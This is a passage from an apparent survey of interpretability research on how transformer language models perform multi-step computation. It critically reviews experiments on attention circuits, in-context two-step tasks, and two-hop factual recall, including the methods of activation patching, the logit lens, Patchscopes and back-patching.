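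The researchers ran each program again with a different digit in place of the 8. They copied vectors from this second run into the first, one position at a time, and counted how often the model's answer changed to the new digit. When the number was not on the first two lines, copying affected the answer first at the 8, then at the "b" in q = b, then at the "q" in z = q. These positions are the right-hand sides of successive assignments, and the effect moved along them from about layer 6 to layer 9.

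The position of "b" in q = b therefore holds the value 8, and a later layer reads it from there. The model is reusing an intermediate value, and an intervention that changes the answer to match supports this. One head took part in both the second and third steps of the chain, so the model also reuses a component. The account is incomplete for the longest chains, where the signal disappeared after the second assignment.

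The model also kept a shortcut it learned early in training. When the number was on the first line, its value usually skipped the chain and went straight to the last token in layer 1. Averaging over all programs would mix the two routes.

Wu and colleagues found separate directions in the residual stream for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the 10 number directions had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the 26 name directions did so 87% of the time. A head that follows the chain has to use the name to find the right line and then pass on the number. Its QK circuit plausibly reads the name directions and its OV circuit the number directions, but these swaps don't test that.

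### Applying a function by copying its pattern

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a task in which the model must reuse a function that the prompt defines only by an example. A simplified prompt starts with the question, A S B. It then lists the colours that the letters stand for, with A for red, B for blue and D for pink. It ends with a worked example of the function S, in which B S D gives pink, blue, pink.

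In the worked example, S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so applying it to A and B should give blue, red, blue.

The model has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the colours, with two layers each. It answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly. (An earlier version of the study, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, reported 98%.) The circuit works in three stages:

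1. In the worked example, the first "pink" attends to D and to S. By comparing their positions, the model can work out that this colour came from the third place in "B S D".
2. In the list of colours, B attends to the B in the question and picks up its place there, which is also third. The word "blue" then attends to B and takes on the same label.
3. To write its first colour, the decoder reads the first "pink" in the worked example and gets "third place". The main output head then attends to the colour labelled "third place in the question", which is blue, and writes blue.

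In the worked example, the decoder repeats the last stage for each colour. The output head's QK circuit matches places, and its OV circuit copies colours. Tang and colleagues checked the OV circuit and found that the vector it writes for a colour points in the direction that raises that colour's score. Because places and colours are separate, the same circuit works for combinations that never appeared in training.

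The researchers identified the heads by replacing outputs with averages, either for every head but one or for one head at a time. They had to remove heads one at a time to find those in the first stage, because the model needs the position of D from one head and the position of S from another. Keeping only these two encoder heads still let place information reach the output head's queries, while removing either one disrupted it. Removing the heads that carry places from the question to the colours disrupted the labels in the output head's keys.

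These ablations measured how clearly the internal vectors encoded places, not whether the answers changed. In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues tested both the output head's attention and the answers. They swapped the position information of the two arguments where it enters the second stage and held the output head's queries fixed. The head then attended to blue where it had attended to red, as the account predicts. Shuffling the position information at random had no such systematic effect.

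But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, so the model often answered correctly even though its main output head attended to the wrong colour. Tang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since two other decoder heads do similar work and removing any single head hardly hurts performance. Although the swap confirms what the head responds to, the head's attention map is a poor predictor of the model's answer.

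They also argue that the circuit applies functions without encoding what the functions mean. In the journal version, they trained linear probes to identify the function from the vectors at every position, and accuracy stayed at chance. In the double exponential task, the model had to infer $a$ because it couldn't use the printed answers for the next step. In this task, the worked example contains everything the model needs, and it can copy the pattern one colour at a time without summarizing it.

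But if the circuit works as described, the three colours in the worked example carry the labels third, first and third, which together define S completely. The narrower conclusion is that no single vector seems to represent the function.

The circuit is also very specialized. Writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance, because the model always treats the second symbol as the function. But Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second model with more layers, fewer heads and longer functions, so it isn't specific to one training run.

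### Sudoku heads that rule digits out

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) studies an eight-layer model that solves Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Each token places one digit in one cell, for example a 5 in row 1, column 1. The model reads the clues and a marker that ends them, then writes its own placements. It completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles.

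The researchers averaged each head's attention from the end marker over 6,400 puzzles and plotted it on the nine-by-nine grid. Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on a single box, a band (three boxes side by side) or a stack (three boxes on top of one another). Some heads covered a band but attended more to one of its boxes, and several heads sometimes shared a region. Evenly spread attention would give a box 11% and a band 33%, so a head counts as specialized only if its share is much higher than that.

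Arranging the average by cell makes it easy to see which part of the board a head reads, even though the clues differ between puzzles. It doesn't show what the head does with a clue. A head that reads a 3 in column 4 might promote other 3s, rule them out or just record that the cell is full.

Kniazev and Fijalkow multiplied each head's output by the matrix that produces the final scores. For a head that reads a stack, the result depended on which digits were already in each column. If a column contained a 3, the head lowered the score of 3 in every cell of that column and slightly raised it in the stack's other two columns. If the column had no 3, the head raised the score of 3 throughout it. Heads for rows, boxes and bands behaved the same way. Like the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to digits partly to rule them out.

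This calculation captures only a head's direct effect on the scores and ignores anything later layers do with its output. To measure the full effect, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads at the end marker with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. They then looked at illegal placements, such as a second 3 in a column that already had one:

| Head's region | Change in illegal scores there | Change in illegal scores in a similar region elsewhere |
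|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Illegal placements became more likely in each head's own region and slightly less likely in the comparison region. A score increase of 1.43 multiplies the odds of an illegal placement by about four, relative to a placement whose score is unchanged. This confirms that the three heads help rule out digits where their maps suggest. It doesn't show that any one of them is essential, because the results are score changes, not counts of illegal moves.

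The ablation also tests only what the heads write. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they can't fully explain how the heads select their regions, whereas Exoo and colleagues and Tang and colleagues traced the match between query and key. Methods for tracing this match in larger models are recent. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features in the model's vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* says that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

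### What the Sudoku model keeps at the marker

The middle layers build a summary of the board at the end marker. From layer 4 onwards, linear probes detected with perfect accuracy whether each digit was present in each row, column and box. Probes for the digit in a particular cell were only about 80% accurate. The 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes are enough to work out which digits the rules still allow in any empty cell.

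To test whether the model uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the summary so that the digit the model was about to place seemed to be already present in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, this lowered the placement's score from about 17 to −8 and changed the model's first choice in more than 99% of cases. About 73% of the new first choices were legal on the original board, so the change usually didn't just scramble the computation. However, the same kind of change lowered the score by 14 even at the earliest layer they tried, long before the summary had formed, so some of the effect may come from something other than the facts they meant to change.

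The last MLP then selects the model's move. Before this MLP ran, when a cell had only one possible digit, that digit already had the cell's highest score 98.8% of the time. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit, and raise the scores of all nine digits for that cell. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct digit's probability by 0.59 and slightly raised the other cell's score.

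The heads might fetch only the printed clues, or they might fetch results that earlier layers computed at the clue positions. The directions that encode the summary at the end marker also encode it at later positions, where it reflects the current board. It is also unclear whether the model updates the old summary as it fills in the board or rebuilds it from all the placements each time. To find out, we could change one fact in the summary at the marker while leaving every placement token alone, then check whether that fact also changes at the next position.

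## Two-step tasks taught by example to large language models

Most of the models discussed so far were small and learned one kind of problem from scratch. Large language models can also learn a new two-step task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters do this.

In one of the study's 15 two-step tasks, a prompt might contain five examples such as good → Bad, followed by the query "fast". To answer "Slow", the model has to find the antonym and then capitalise it. The prompt never shows intermediate values such as "slow". In some tasks, the model has to recall a fact and then reformat or translate it, for example by naming a country's capital in lower case. In others, it has to pick an item from a list and then do something with it, for example by naming the capital of the last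 of three countries.

Yang and colleagues claim that the model picks up the rules for the two steps at different layers and that it also carries out the steps at different layers. These claims need separate evidence, because a model could collect both rules before it used either.

### Hiding the examples from one layer upwards

For the first claim, they used layer-from context masking, a method from Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*. This attention knockout stops all tokens from attending to the examples from layer $\ell$ upwards. The model has to finish the task with the information the query's tokens gathered in the lower layers, where attention works as usual. Repeating this for every $\ell$ shows up to which layer the model still needs to attend to the examples.

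Sia and colleagues used the method on translation between English and French. When masking started in the early layers, the models barely translated. Performance rose steeply as the start of masking moved through a few middle layers, then levelled off well before the last layer. In the 32-layer LLaMA models, it levelled off at about layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. A control that also hid the sentence to be translated showed that the models depended on attention to that sentence until much later layers. The plateau therefore marks the point where a model can translate without further attention to the examples, though it still has to attend to the sentence itself.

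Yang and colleagues ran 500 prompts per two-step task, with five random seeds, and counted how often the model gave the intermediate answer and how often it gave the final one. In one task, the model often gave the intermediate answer, "slow", when masking started fairly early, and the final answer, "Slow", when it started later. As masking starts later, accuracy on the intermediate answer falls and accuracy on the final answer rises, so the two curves form an X. A model that learned the task as a single step would go from useless answers to "Slow" without answering "slow" in between.

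Damage from the masking is unlikely to explain the X. Masking most of the prompt greatly increases the remaining attention weights, but a model that was merely disrupted would not keep producing the right antonym. At the layers where "slow" dominates, the query's tokens evidently contain enough information for the model to find antonyms but not to capitalise them.

It's less certain that the model learns two separate rules. A single description of the whole task that grew stronger from layer to layer could also produce an X, if a weak version were enough to produce the antonym but only a strong one produced the capital letter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, which makes the crossing easier to see.

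The curves also don't show when the information reaches the position that gives the answer. As with other knockouts, information can still arrive through intermediate tokens, which *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) also describes in models that answer questions about images. Yang and colleagues' mask limits this by applying to every token, but it starts only at layer $\ell$. For example, the word "fast" may have picked up information from the examples in layer 5, and the last position may get it from that word in layer 20.

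They repeated the masking on 69 longer instructions from a benchmark called TRACE, hiding only the constraints on the answer. Scores for following the required format rose sharply when masking started between layers 17 and 20, while scores for tone and required content rose gradually. So the model needs to attend to different constraints up to different layers. But the format isn't computed from the tone, so this result has little bearing on tasks where one step uses the result of another.

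### Patching a composite task into its subtasks

If a model has separate information about each step, that information might work by itself. To test this, Yang and colleagues invented cross-task patching. They ran the model on 100 prompts for a composite task and, at each layer, averaged the vectors at the last position. They then gave the model a prompt for one subtask with no examples, such as a single word whose antonym it should give, and replaced the vector at the last position with this average.

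They tried every layer and kept the best result. The strength of a subtask is the share of the benefit of real examples that the patch recovers:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\max_{\ell} \text{Acc}_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \text{Acc}_{\text{no examples}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{with examples}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no examples}}}$$

Suppose a model gets 10% of antonyms right without examples and 80% with them. A strength of 0.92 would then mean 74% after the patch. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper highlights six tasks:

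| Composite task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capital letter | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital of a country, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last of three countries, then its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| The adjective among verbs, then its antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last of three items, then its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The average of these twelve numbers is 0.66, which Yang and colleagues report as their main result. Almost none of the individual values are close to that average, since in every row one step transfers well and the other poorly. The average over all 15 tasks is about 0.60 for this model and between 0.48 and 0.57 for the other three.

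The strong results on second steps are limited evidence that the averaged vector encodes those steps separately. Suppose the vector contains only the complete rule "take the last country and name its capital". The prompt for the second subtask contains a single country, which is also the last one, so the complete rule gives the right answer and could produce the strength of 0.98 without any separate information about capitals.

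The same reasoning explains why capitalising a word has a strength of only 0.24 when the vector comes from the antonym task, but 0.99 when it comes from a task that capitalises the last item of a list. For the word "fast", the complete list rule gives the correct "Fast", while the complete antonym rule gives "Slow", which counts as wrong. The 0.24 may mean that the vector has little information about capitals, or that this information comes together with the instruction to find an antonym.

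The high strengths for first steps are better evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim. The full rule of finding an antonym and capitalising it would turn "fast" into "Slow", but the antonym subtask requires "slow". A strength of 0.92 on this subtask therefore means that, at some layer, the vector makes the model find antonyms without capitalising them. Similarly, vectors from a task that names a landmark's country in French have a strength of 0.93 for naming the country in English.

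These vectors carry a rule. Each is an average over 100 prompts with different queries, so it can't contain the intermediate value for any one prompt.

### The logit lens

To test whether the model also carries out the steps in order, researchers need to look for the intermediate value. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens applies the matrix that turns a model's last vector into scores for possible next tokens to the vectors in earlier layers, as if the network ended there. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no training, so it can't learn the task by itself.

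For each layer, Yang and colleagues recorded the reciprocal rank of each candidate answer, which is 1 if the answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. In the task of giving a country's capital in lower case, the reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer ("Paris" for France) peaks in the middle layers. A few layers later, the final answer, "paris", overtakes it. They report the same pattern across their tasks.

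This fits the second claim, but it doesn't show that the model computes "paris" from "Paris". "Paris" is the far more common spelling, so it might be the model's best guess until information about the format arrives.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports less consistent results. The study applied the logit lens to 18 two-step tasks, mainly in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When the model found an antonym and translated it into Spanish, the English antonym was clearly readable in the intermediate layers. In other tasks, including some chains of facts, the model gave correct answers with no readable intermediate value. When the task was to add a number and then double the result, whether the intermediate value was readable depended on whether the number added was 10 or 100. In 82% of individual examples, the intermediate signal was either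 very weak or strong. The signal was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on a task.

A value that the lens cannot read might still be present, because the lens can only find information stored in the same form as the model's output. It also fails to give plausible predictions for some models, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). But Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results with a second decoding method. They also found that the unreadable values were mostly in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding roughly gives the answer. In those tasks, the model may not need an intermediate step.

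They then tested whether the intermediate value affects the answer. They ran a prompt asking for the antonym of one word in German, took the vector where the English antonym was most readable, and copied it into a prompt asking for the antonym of another word in Spanish. If the model translates the antonym in the copied vector, it should now output the new antonym in Spanish. In tasks of this kind, the score for that answer rose by 0.20 on average, while the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. The score for the new antonym in German also rose, by 0.24, so the vector carried more than the intermediate value.

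The patch therefore mostly damaged the answer and only sometimes changed it to match. Still, the researchers inserted the vector about 70% of the way through the query's tokens, so attention must have carried its effect to the last position. This hints that the model retrieves an intermediate value from a few tokens earlier.

### What the query can fetch from the examples

The masking and cross-task patching experiments could not have shown the final step reading a stored intermediate result from an earlier block. The value "slow" depends on the query "fast", which comes after all the examples, so no example block can contain it. The examples can supply only the rule. Masking shows how long the model needs the examples, but it remains unclear whether the query reads a finished rule from them or only the raw word pairs. The same uncertainty applies to the small model trained on subtask blocks.

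*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) resolved a similar uncertainty for a one-step task. Each prompt labels example sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant remarks, and the model has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao compared prompts that differed in one detail, and copied keys or values at the label tokens from one prompt into the other.

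In one experiment, researchers replaced an example's sentence with one of the opposite class but kept its label. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this lowered the preference for the correct label by 2.87, measured as a difference in log-probability. Copying only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the altered prompt produced 2.35 of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. When the researchers swapped the two labels instead, the values at the label tokens carried the effect.

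So the position of "bar" comes to hold the class of the preceding sentence, which the model has computed and the token itself doesn't contain. When the model later processes the query, this stored result affects which labels the heads attend to, not what they copy. This is good evidence of reuse, in an unusual form. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) gives a related account of another model, in which higher layers combine representations of the individual examples to identify the task. No comparable experiment has separated keys from values in Yang and colleagues' two-step prompts.

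### When examples of single steps do harm

All the examples in Yang and colleagues' prompts show the composite task. Liu and colleagues also included examples of the single steps and found that these usually made pretrained models worse at the composite task. They argue that this happens because the models fail to recognise that the query combines two steps, and part of their evidence comes from the models' attention.

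The prompts mark each step with a symbol the models had never seen used that way. An asterisk before two words means "replace both with their opposites", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them means "swap", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The composite query "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The tasks come from *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024). In that paper, Llama models could capitalise words or swap them with nearly 90% accuracy, but reached only about 20% or less on the combination when the prompt showed just the single steps.

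Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a fixed set of examples, ten for each single step and five for the composite task, followed by one query. They did this for 100 single-step queries and 100 composite queries, and computed the cosine similarity between the attention outputs for every pair of queries in three middle layers. For opposites plus swapping, which the model did badly, the outputs for a single-step query and a composite query were about as similar as those for two queries of the same kind. For opposites plus past tense, which it did well, the outputs for the two kinds of query were much less similar.

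They conclude that the model fails on the first task because it can't distinguish the two kinds of query. The similarity results alone don't justify this. All 200 prompts share the same examples and format, which can make the vectors similar overall even if they differ in a few directions that later layers use. The hash sign also directly marks "* Rich Humble #" as a different request from "* Rich Humble". And the comparison covers only two tasks, which differ in kind as well as accuracy, since one swaps the order of words and the other puts them in the past tense.

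Liu and colleagues also averaged the attention from query tokens to tokens in each group of examples, again in three layers of Mistral-7B. The composite examples received somewhat more attention than the single-step ones, but of the same order of magnitude. Heads that attend regardless of content would produce a result close to this, but so would a mix of heads in which one attends to the composite examples, another to the opposites and a third to the swaps. Liu and colleagues concede that the model could be using the groups in different, clever ways, and rely on their other experiments to argue that it isn't.

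Those experiments are more convincing. When the researchers added more examples of opposites, the models more often replaced the words without swapping them and gave fewer correct composite answers. In another test, the researchers gave the composite examples and the query symbols from an unrelated task, and extra single-step examples then had little effect. Changing the words in the composite examples but keeping the symbols did not have this result. So the models seem to match the query to any example with a familiar symbol and do what that example does.

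But failure to recognise the composite task doesn't fully explain why single-step examples do harm. Liu and colleagues labelled every example and query as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite", which should make recognition easy. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 11.4 percentage points in all nine models they tested, yet more single-step examples still did harm. They attribute the remaining problem to alignment, meaning that a model may recognise that an example shows a single step but fail to identify which step of the composite task it is.

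Writing out the intermediate result in the composite examples did not remove the harm either. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its first step, but then answered "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink". Liu and colleagues think the model applied both operations in the second step. The model might equally have ignored the intermediate result and swapped the words of the original query. Both explanations give the same answer because taking opposites twice restores the original words, but the model reuses its intermediate result only in the first.

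Their most successful remedy was to number the steps and rewrite each single-step example as a composite one with a gap. An example of swapping, for instance, has question marks for step 1, the original words for step 2 and the swapped words for step 3. With 30 examples of each single step and two of the composite task, this raised average accuracy in 11 of 12 models compared with ordinary examples. In the larger Mistral model, it rose from 71.2% to 87.5%.

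## Two-hop factual questions and the order of layers

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model needs two facts from its training: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon, whom the sentence never names, the bridge entity. Here the prompt specifies what to look up, whereas in the two-step tasks taught by example, the model had to work out what to do from the prompt.

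Different layers store different knowledge, and each layer runs only once at each position. Suppose that only layers 5 to 15 can look up a person's spouse. If the vector at "Imagine" represents John Lennon by layer 8, attention can copy that information to the last token in time for layers 9 to 15 to retrieve Yoko Ono. If the vector doesn't represent Lennon until layer 20, the layers that could look up his spouse have already run, so the model fails even though it stores both facts. The same problem occurs when the 7 appears in layer 20 but only layer 12 can double it.

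### Filtering out shortcuts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from the database Wikidata and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

A model can answer correctly without making both hops. If "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in the training text, the model may have linked them directly. It may also guess a famous spouse. To filter out these shortcuts, Biran and colleagues dropped a query if the model gave the right answer to a shortened version, either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left between 70,334 and 74,056 queries per model.

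Some shortcuts can pass these filters, because a model might need every word of the query and still answer "Yoko Ono" directly, without the intermediate step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues used a stricter filter in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluding queries whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, so at least some two-hop answers don't come from shortcuts.

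Biran and colleagues then compared two groups of queries. In one, the model answered both the first hop and the full query correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed on the full query. After sampling, each group had between 172 and 656 queries per model.

### Reading a vector with Patchscopes

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, so the researchers used the method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which has a model describe one of its own vectors in words. They saved the vector at "Imagine" after a given layer. They then gave the model a second prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by an "x", and replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one. If the model went on to write about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as decoded from that layer.

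The table shows the mean layer at which each entity first became decodable when the model answered correctly, with the share of queries where it ever did:

| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
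| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model, the bridge appears at "Imagine" well before the answer appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers find Lennon and the higher ones find his spouse. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar order in a model trained on two-hop facts, with the bridge already readable at layer 5.

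The middle column fits less well. If Lennon reaches the last token and the model then retrieves his spouse there, the bridge should appear at that position before the answer. For the three largest LLaMA models (8B, 13B and 70B), the answer comes first on average. Each average covers only the queries where decoding worked, so the columns describe partly different queries. Even so, the order at the last token is less clear than the order between the two positions.

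The hypothesis that failures come from finding the bridge too late also has mixed support. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed queries and layer 8.9 in successful ones. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed queries.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information. For example, a vector that represents only the song might lead the model to write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon. If that output counts as a success, Patchscopes will detect the bridge before the original computation has reached it.

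Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested where decoded facts come from. They trained a model on invented people and had a second model, not trained on those people, describe its vectors. Patchscopes recovered none of the invented facts. When only the describing model had been trained on the facts, its descriptions included them in 24% to 50% of cases. Biran and colleagues used the same model to produce the vectors and to describe them, so the same facts would be available at both steps. It remains uncertain whether the inspected vector already contained Lennon or the model identified him while describing it.

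Some successes may also be luck, because the study made so many attempts. For each layer inspected, it inserted the vector at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three texts each time. In a 32-layer model this gives 96 texts, any one of which could count as a success. Li and colleagues suspect that some Patchscopes hits in their own tests, on attributes with few possible values such as favourite sports, were lucky guesses among many outputs. The average first successful layer is especially sensitive to lucky hits, since a single one in layer 2 sets the value for the whole query.

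### Transfer to the last token

To test whether information moves from "Imagine" to the last token, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two positions over windows of seven layers. They counted a transfer as detected if the model lost the correct answer or, for queries it already got wrong, if its text changed at all. They also looked for the bridge at the last token with Patchscopes and by converting what each layer added there into token scores. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

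We can infer little from these figures about what information moved. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", only "Imagine" and the "is" after it can contain anything about the song, so any answer that depends on the song requires a transfer from "Imagine" to "is". The model might transfer John Lennon's identity, or it might transfer features of the song and work out the rest at the last token. Knockout can't distinguish these, just as it couldn't distinguish fetching the 7 from fetching the 4. The combined percentage also doesn't show how often each method succeeded. Patchscopes found the bridge at the last token in only 25% to 75% of cases.

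### Back-patching

If a model finds the bridge too late, moving it to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tried this with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the query and save the vector at one position after a high layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same query again, and insert the saved vector at the same position in a lower layer, such as layer 6.
3. Let the model continue from there and see whether its answer is now correct.

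They tried back-patching at "Imagine" and, separately, at the last token, for every pair of a higher and a lower layer. A failed query counted as repaired if any pair produced the correct answer. They repaired 32% to 66% of failed queries, depending on the model and position. They also report that 100% of the correct queries stayed correct, but this doesn't show that back-patching is harmless, because a query counted as staying correct if even one pair gave the correct answer.

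A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 attempts independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of failed queries would count as repaired. The attempts are far from independent because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the true share repaired by chance could be much lower. The paper reports no control, so we can't tell how much of the 32% to 66% is due to chance.

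A useful control would be to run the same search with vectors from unrelated queries and count how often the correct answer to the original query appears. Researchers could also choose the best pair of layers on one set of queries and test only that pair on a new set, but this would miss real repairs if different queries need different pairs. *Racing Thoughts* (2024), which used back-patching on ambiguous words, gained over 30% by searching the pairs separately for each question, and no single pair matched that gain. The paper's explanation is that different questions need different pairs. Lucky hits would produce the same gap, so the search also needs the control with unrelated vectors.

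Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, ran both checks on a 3-billion-parameter model that had to add two numbers of days to a weekday. The control vectors came from prompts with a different answer. After trying 78 pairs, Serval retested the best two:

| Test | Layer 16 into 13: patched / control | Layer 19 into 10: patched / control |
|---|---|---|
| 210 questions used to choose the pairs | 36.7% / 29.0% | 33.3% / 31.9% |
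| 420 questions in a second run | 38.8% / 36.0% | 40.0% / 31.2% |

The two pairs swapped places. In a third run, on 420 fresh questions, the first pair beat its control by 8.6 percentage points and the second fell slightly below its own. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second hop. Even this control is lenient, because a vector that carries a different answer may push the model towards that answer and make the real patch look better by comparison. Weekday sums are also very different from facts about musicians, so the result doesn't refute Biran and colleagues, but it does show how small the effect can be when compared with a control.

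In the original study, back-patching at the last token worked best when it moved vectors from high layers to low ones, and it almost never worked at either position when the vector entered a high layer. The hypothesis predicts this, since the vector has to arrive before the layers that can use it. But a vector inserted near the top also leaves few layers that could change the model's answer, so accidental corrections would be rare there too.

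Extra computation could also explain a repair, because back-patching sends a vector through some layers twice. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tried to isolate this effect in models that process images and text by back-patching image tokens and, as a control, the corresponding text. Back-patching the image tokens usually helped more, but on factual recall two of the models gained almost nothing from it and did worse than with the control in over half the settings.

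In an ordinary forward pass, no vector travels from layer 20 to layer 6, so a successful repair by back-patching shows what the lower layers could do with the vector, not what the model does when it answers by itself. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier reported a similar repair, in which they moved the vector from the end of a first-hop description into the second-hop prompt. Accuracy rose from 19.57% to 50%, but they tested only 46 queries and again counted a query as correct if any pair of layers worked. They also used their knowledge of how each question was built to choose the positions.

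### Inserting the bridge directly

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran a more specific test by inserting a known entity, whereas back-patching moves whatever a vector contains. For John Lennon, this would mean taking the model's vector for his name from the sentence "This is about John Lennon" and placing it at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in the full question.

On new questions, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% when the vector entered an early or middle layer, such as layers 2 to 10 of a 28-layer model. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%. Inserting the vector in a late layer didn't help. This supports the central claim of the "hopping too late" account, that the right entity is of little use in the wrong layer, without relying on Patchscopes.

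Shi also used models fine-tuned on a new fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. These models could reproduce the fact but often failed to use it in a two-hop question. Inserting the vector for the new entity raised one model's accuracy from at most 28% to about 54%, while inserting an unrelated entity in the same place gave at most 20%. The answer therefore depends on which bridge entity is inserted, and disturbing the vector alone doesn't explain the gain. This is close to the swap test needed to show reuse, but the researcher supplied the bridge, and the model may not form such a clear one by itself.

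### Back Attention

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied prompts with the opposite word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. In 568 queries where all three entities were people, a 7-billion-parameter model preferred the correct answer 52.3% of the time. It preferred the bridge (here Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4% of cases and the answer that skips the first hop (here Mozart's own spouse) in 5.3%.

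The causal mask helps explain the second figure. It makes the vectors at "mother" the same as they would be in "Mozart's mother is", so the high layers there move toward predicting "Maria". In the failures, the last token drew more on these high layers. By then few layers remained to look up Maria's spouse, and the transferred vector raised the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold". Yu and colleagues agree only partly with Biran and colleagues, because in Yu and colleagues' analysis the high layers contain knowledge for the second hop, but it has too little effect.

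Their remedy is an extra attention component that lets a lower layer read higher ones. The model first runs normally. In a second pass, back attention computes

$$B = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_s W_Q)(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

where $h_s$ contains the vectors entering the lower layer, $h_t$ contains the higher-layer vectors from the first pass, and $d'$ is the size of the component's queries and keys. The component has its own weight matrices. The model adds $B$ to the input of the lower layer and recomputes everything above it. Unlike back-patching, this lets the network learn which positions to read. It is similar in spirit to the Feedback Transformer, but people can add it to a model that already exists.

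In a small test on sums of two or three numbers, a one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. The researchers also added back attention at layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop factual questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and by 30 to 34 percentage points in the other three.

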